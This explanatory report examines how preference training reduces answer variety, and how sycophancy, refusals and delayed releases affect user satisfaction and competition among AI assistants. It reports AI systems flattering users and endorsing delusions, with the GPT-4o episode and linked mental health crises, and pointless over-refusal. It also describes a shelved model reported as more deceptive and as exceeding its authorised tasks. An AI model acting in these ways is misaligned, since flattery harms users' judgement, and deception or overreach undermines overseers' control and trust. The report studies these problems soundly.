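Researchers measure variety by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, generated 16 answers to each prompt and averaged three measures. The first uses a model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the lists. The second estimates whether one answer logically implies another, and the third counts distinct words and phrases.

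"The keeper died alone" and "He passed away with nobody near" share no words but mean nearly the same, so they would score much higher for variety on the third measure than on the first. Janiak and colleagues compared four methods of preference training on an older model, LLaMA-7B. The methods had similar averaged scores but differed on the measure of meaning. A developer could therefore find that a method preserves variety or reduces it, depending on the measure.

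Counting the different answers is enough to measure variety when answers are short. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. GPT-4o produced only about 255 different names, 74 cities and 38 occupations.

Like people surveyed about single videos, people who rate one answer at a time can't notice any of this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Each reader could therefore be more satisfied even though readers as a group got less variety.

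### Rewarding rare answers

Lanchantin and colleagues' diverse preference optimisation changes which answers DPO learns from. For each prompt, the model writes many answers, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO trains the model to favour the best answer over the worst, whereas the new method trains it to favour the most unusual of the high-scoring answers over the most common of the low-scoring ones. A setting called ρ determines how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as high-scoring, so raising it increases variety but lowers scores.

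On the task of inventing people, the method raised average variety, the share of valid answers that were unique, from 24% to 54% with no loss in the quality score. Ordinary DPO in the same setting lowered variety to 9%. This task favours the method because a rare name is as good as a common one.

In a harder test, Lanchantin and colleagues first had models list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the lists were 74.6% more varied than with ordinary DPO and scored 6.4% lower. The researchers then used the words to prompt the original Llama 3.1 8B to write full paragraphs, 16 for each title.

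| Source of the five words | Unique words in the stories | Compared with DPO | Quality score | Compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | +8% | 0.1609 | −1.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | – | 0.1638 | – |
| Diverse, ρ = 10% | 737 | +4% | 0.1625 | −0.8% |
| Diverse, ρ = 20% | 784 | +11% | 0.1603 | −2.1% |
| Diverse, ρ = 30% | 814 | +15% | 0.1600 | −2.3% |
| Diverse, ρ = 40% | 844 | +19% | 0.1581 | −3.5% |
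| Diverse, ρ = 50% | 921 | +30% | 0.1528 | −6.7% |

Here, each 5% of extra variety lowered the score by about 1%. That percentage is only a rough guide, because reward scores have no natural zero. The scores also come from a reward model rather than readers. If the model has learned raters' preference for familiar text, it will give unusual stories lower scores even when they are just as good, and the true loss in quality will be smaller than the loss shown in the table.

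*Forty Shades of Blue* trains a single model to produce a different kind of good answer in each of several numbered modes. A user, or the product's software, could then switch modes to get something new.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling restores variety without training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a set with probabilities gives something closer to the full range it originally learned. When they asked for US states this way, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text. Direct requests mostly produced California and Texas.

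In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. They also report a 25.7% rise in human evaluation scores, though a higher score for a varied set of jokes wouldn't mean each joke was funnier. They found that quality declines if the model has to write too many answers at once.

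Most of the method's benefit seems to come from asking for all the answers in one list, which people can do with any assistant, rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for a list, using simple questions with many possible answers. In 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. When the instructions were in the system prompt, it covered 76.3% with the plain request and 77.6% with probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities in both cases.

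This variety helps people who see several answers and need only one they like, as with the film suggestions in Peng and colleagues' model. Someone who asks for a single joke is probably better off with the typical one.

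## When users prefer the less safe assistant and can switch

Better training can avoid much of the loss in accuracy or variety described so far, because the lost ability had little to do with the harm. It helps less when users like the unsafe trait itself, and flattery is the clearest case. An assistant that agrees with everything may encourage a bad decision or a delusion, yet people may rate it highly and come back to it. If one company removes the flattery, its users can switch to another company's assistant.

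### The update that testers liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. It had gone ahead with the release because test users seemed to like the update, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests a model had to pass before launch measured sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told them that test users preferred the update's answers and were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI's own account gives no figure for return visits. If the employees are right, flattery raised both ratings and retention, at least during the test, so a company couldn't have caught the problem by tracking retention instead of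 thumbs-up clicks.

OpenAI's most vocal users hated the GPT‑4o update after it launched. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". People who complain online may not be typical users, and flattery may please people only until they notice it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The post includes no data on whether long-term satisfaction would have fallen if the update had stayed.

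The withdrawal didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back no further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, but they are why flattery counts as a safety problem.

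### "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back more on delusional thinking, and outside psychiatrists judged it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", according to the New York Times. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages said he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

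The 5% was a target for growth, so it doesn't measure how many users the safer model had lost. The report also doesn't establish that safety put people off, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in tone, ability and how it handled delusions, and rival products were improving. The memo is still good evidence that, within about two months of the launch, managers saw the safer model's weak appeal as a commercial problem.

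OpenAI's public response included changes to both tone and rules. It let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", which does not necessarily make the assistant less safe. Altman also announced that OpenAI would relax a content restriction by allowing adults to have erotic conversations. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

### The retirement of GPT-4o

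OpenAI planned to drop GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but kept it for paying customers after users protested. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

People protested again, and messages about the model flooded the chat of a live podcast with Altman, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some complaints were about tone and others about safety features, including guardrails that checked for signs of health problems and discouraged users from forming relationships with the chatbot.

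Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily use in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger. The percentage also understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and most users couldn't select it. If 5% of users were paying customers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Some who chose it wanted it for creative work rather than comfort. Still, the large majority of people who could have kept GPT-4o stopped using it, and the small minority who minded a great deal would barely affect average satisfaction.

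OpenAI says that feedback from these users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, also aimed to improve tone and conversational flow, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. A company could give these users what they missed without going back to an assistant that endorses delusions if they mainly missed the warmth, but not if they missed being agreed with.

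### Agreement or warmth?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant over eight exchanges. The assistant affirmed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Across the experiments, people rated the affirming answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar questions. After these chats, those the assistant had affirmed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

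In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement. A warm, human-like style had no clear effect on ratings of quality or people's willingness to return, while agreement raised both. This suggests that a friendly manner may not make up for removing flattery. However, participants read a single reply about an imaginary dilemma, whereas some people's attachment to GPT-4o had grown over months of conversation.

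In these experiments, the alternative to the flattering assistant told people they were wrong, so dislike of criticism may explain part of the gap. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and gave every version the same instructions on tone. After chatting briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 500 people chose one to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with a third under an even split. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best. But 45% preferred one of the others, so a less flattering assistant would still attract many users.

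The same team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to the flattering assistant talked to it every other day about personal matters. They consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral assistant did, and they felt more and more understood as the weeks went on. So the appeal of flattery doesn't seem to wear off quickly, and a company that judged an update after three weeks would probably have reached the same verdict as after one session.

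People with the flattering assistant reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. The effect was small and the measure was exploratory. If the harm is real, ratings of the assistant would not reflect it, because the assistant seems better partly by making friends and family seem worse in comparison.

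### How much flattery users reward

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The "objective" prompt instructed the model to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. Two others instructed it to flatter gently or strongly, and the default version had no special instructions. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The accuracy figures come from a separate benchmark in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

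| Version | Accepts the user's framing | Correct after repeated pushback | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | – |
| Default | 50% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Gently flattering | 59% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 72% | 9% | +0.52 |

Average satisfaction was 4.41 with the default version and 3.76 with the objective one, which is 15% lower. Strong flattery did not detectably raise satisfaction above the default. For this model, a company could therefore remove any flattery beyond the default without losing approval, but it would lose some if it made the assistant more independent than the default.

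That loss may be partly avoidable, because Naveed and Fain's prompts changed tone along with agreement, and they say they can't tell which change people disliked. People also talked with the objective version for as long as with the others. In a second experiment, 198 people each used one of the four versions to improve emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The emails were short and simple, though, and honest criticism might matter more for a business plan.

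All three research teams asked people what they thought or which assistant they would choose. None observed whether people came back to a product on their own, so the main evidence that flattery raises retention is still what the four OpenAI employees told the New York Times.

### Market shares when some assistants refuse

Users may switch assistants to get answers to risky requests, as well as for flattery. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a paper from the London School of Economics, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) study how refusals affect competition. They use votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where normal answers almost always beat ethical refusals. From these votes, they estimate a discrete choice model of whether people make risky requests and which assistant they prefer, given that it may refuse.

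A discrete choice model assigns each option a value, u, and assumes that people usually pick the option with the highest value but also have tastes the model can't observe. In the common logit version, the share of people who pick assistant j is

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

With two assistants, this is the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier. Suppose 20% of requests are risky, assistant A's answers are worth 1, assistant B's are worth 0, and a refusal is worth 3 less than an answer from the same assistant. If A refuses 60% of risky requests, its average value on them is 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8. If B refuses 10%, its average value is 0 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.3, so users send B most of the risky requests even though its answers are worse.

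| Risky requests refused by A | Risky requests refused by B | A's share of ordinary requests | A's share of risky requests | A's share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 60% | 10% | 73% | 38% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Kireyev and Vitorino find the same pattern in the LMArena votes. Compared with open-source models, proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares, but refuse more often. These refusals reduce market concentration because they let weaker open-source models compete for the risky requests. Requiring every company to follow the same policy could increase concentration by giving proprietary models a larger share, as in the last row.

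The example assumes that people choose an assistant separately for each request. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a related study of LMArena votes, also considers the opposite extreme, in which each user commits to a single company. Suppose half of a user's requests are risky. When A raises its refusal rate from 10% to 60%, the chance that this user commits to A falls from 73% to 56%. If they leave, A also loses their ordinary requests, which it would have answered well. Refusals are therefore a greater commercial risk when people want one assistant for everything.

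Votes on a free test site are also a weak guide to which product people will use or pay for. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets closer to real behaviour by comparing how often users sent another message after a model refused a request and after it answered a nearly identical one. The comparison covers 15 models on two public chat services. Because of randomness in how models answer, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers such similar requests, so the logs of past conversations contain a rough natural experiment.

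Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original 2023 GPT-4. These figures could understate dissatisfaction, since someone who angrily repeats a refused request counts as still engaged. But a user ending one conversation is much less serious for a company than a user closing an account, and the logs don't record whether people went to a competitor.

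### One firm or all of them

In the browser experiment described earlier, removing toxic posts from Facebook and other sites reduced the time people spent there, and much of that time went to sites that hadn't changed. A company that adds safety constraints to its assistant alone risks losing use to competitors in the same way. The logit formula shows how much that loss can differ between one company acting alone and all companies acting together.

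Suppose two companies offer assistants that are each worth 3 to users, and using no assistant is worth 0. A safety rule lowers an assistant's value by 0.5. The last column shows how much the average value people get from their best option falls. In this model, that equals the fall in the logarithm of the sum in the fraction's denominator.

| Who adopts the rule | A's share | B's share | No assistant | Average loss to users |
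|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 0 |
| A only | 36.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% | 0.21 |
| Both | 48.0% | 48.0% | 3.9% | 0.48 |

If A adopts the rule alone, it loses 25% of its users, but if both companies adopt it, each loses less than 2%. When the rule lowers a product's value by a small amount, Δ, a company acting alone loses a fraction of its users equal to about Δ times the share of people who don't use its product. If every company adopts the rule, each loses a fraction equal to about Δ times the share of people who use no assistant. The difference is therefore largest when nearly everyone uses some assistant and the products are close substitutes.

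Users, by contrast, lose more than twice as much when both companies adopt the rule as when only one does, because they can't avoid it by switching. Being able to switch lets users get an answer that one assistant pointlessly refused, but it also lets them get flattery or help with something dangerous. A common rule makes sense when the loss to users is smaller than the harm it prevents, or when what they lose was bad for them. It is a poor remedy for over-refusal, because it would impose the same needless refusals on everyone.

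The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many users a real company would lose by making its assistant less flattering. Habit, saved conversations and subscriptions all make people slower to switch than the formula assumes. A company can also make up for lost appeal with a more capable model. Caoui finds that people strongly value capability and that their tastes in assistants differ mainly over style, such as tone and readability. A company with a clear lead in capability can adopt a stricter policy with less risk of losing users than one whose product is nearly the same as its rivals'.

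### What common rules would change

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and companies train on what users prefer. They suggest that regulators could require companies to test for sycophancy before launch. In the example, such a rule would cut A's loss from 25% to less than 2%.

How much companies need this protection depends on where the rule sets the limit. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, a rule against more flattery than the default would have had no measurable effect on satisfaction, so a company could have followed it alone. A rule requiring the objective version would have lowered satisfaction by 15%, and few companies would volunteer for that if their rivals didn't change.

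A rule also has to cover the alternatives that people would use. Suppose the market in the last example also has a free open model worth 1, which the rule doesn't cover. When both companies comply, each loses about 5% of its users instead of less than 2%, and the open model's share rises from 6% to 10%. The people who leave are likely to be those who most want what the rule forbids, so the rule prevents less harm than its market coverage suggests.

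Kireyev and Vitorino's warning about concentration applies to rules that make every policy the same, and a minimum standard would increase concentration less. In the earlier example, if B had to refuse at least 30% of risky requests and A kept refusing 60%, A's overall share would rise from 66% to 69%, versus 73% under a uniform rule. Regulators may have to accept some loss of competition in return for safety, or leave weaker competitors with some advantage on risky requests.

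### Releases that come late

Safety can also reduce user satisfaction by delaying a better model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or sycophancy even when user tests look good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

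Caoui estimates that the value the average user got from the available assistants rose by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025. If one company's assistant improves at that rate, staying a month behind schedule makes it worth roughly 3% less to users than it would have been. Users can avoid part of that loss by switching to a rival that has just released something better, so the delay again hurts the company more than it hurts them.

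The 3% probably overstates what users lost in this case. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. People who give an assistant access to their files or accounts would mind both problems, so some of them would have been more satisfied with a better model a month later than with this one on time.
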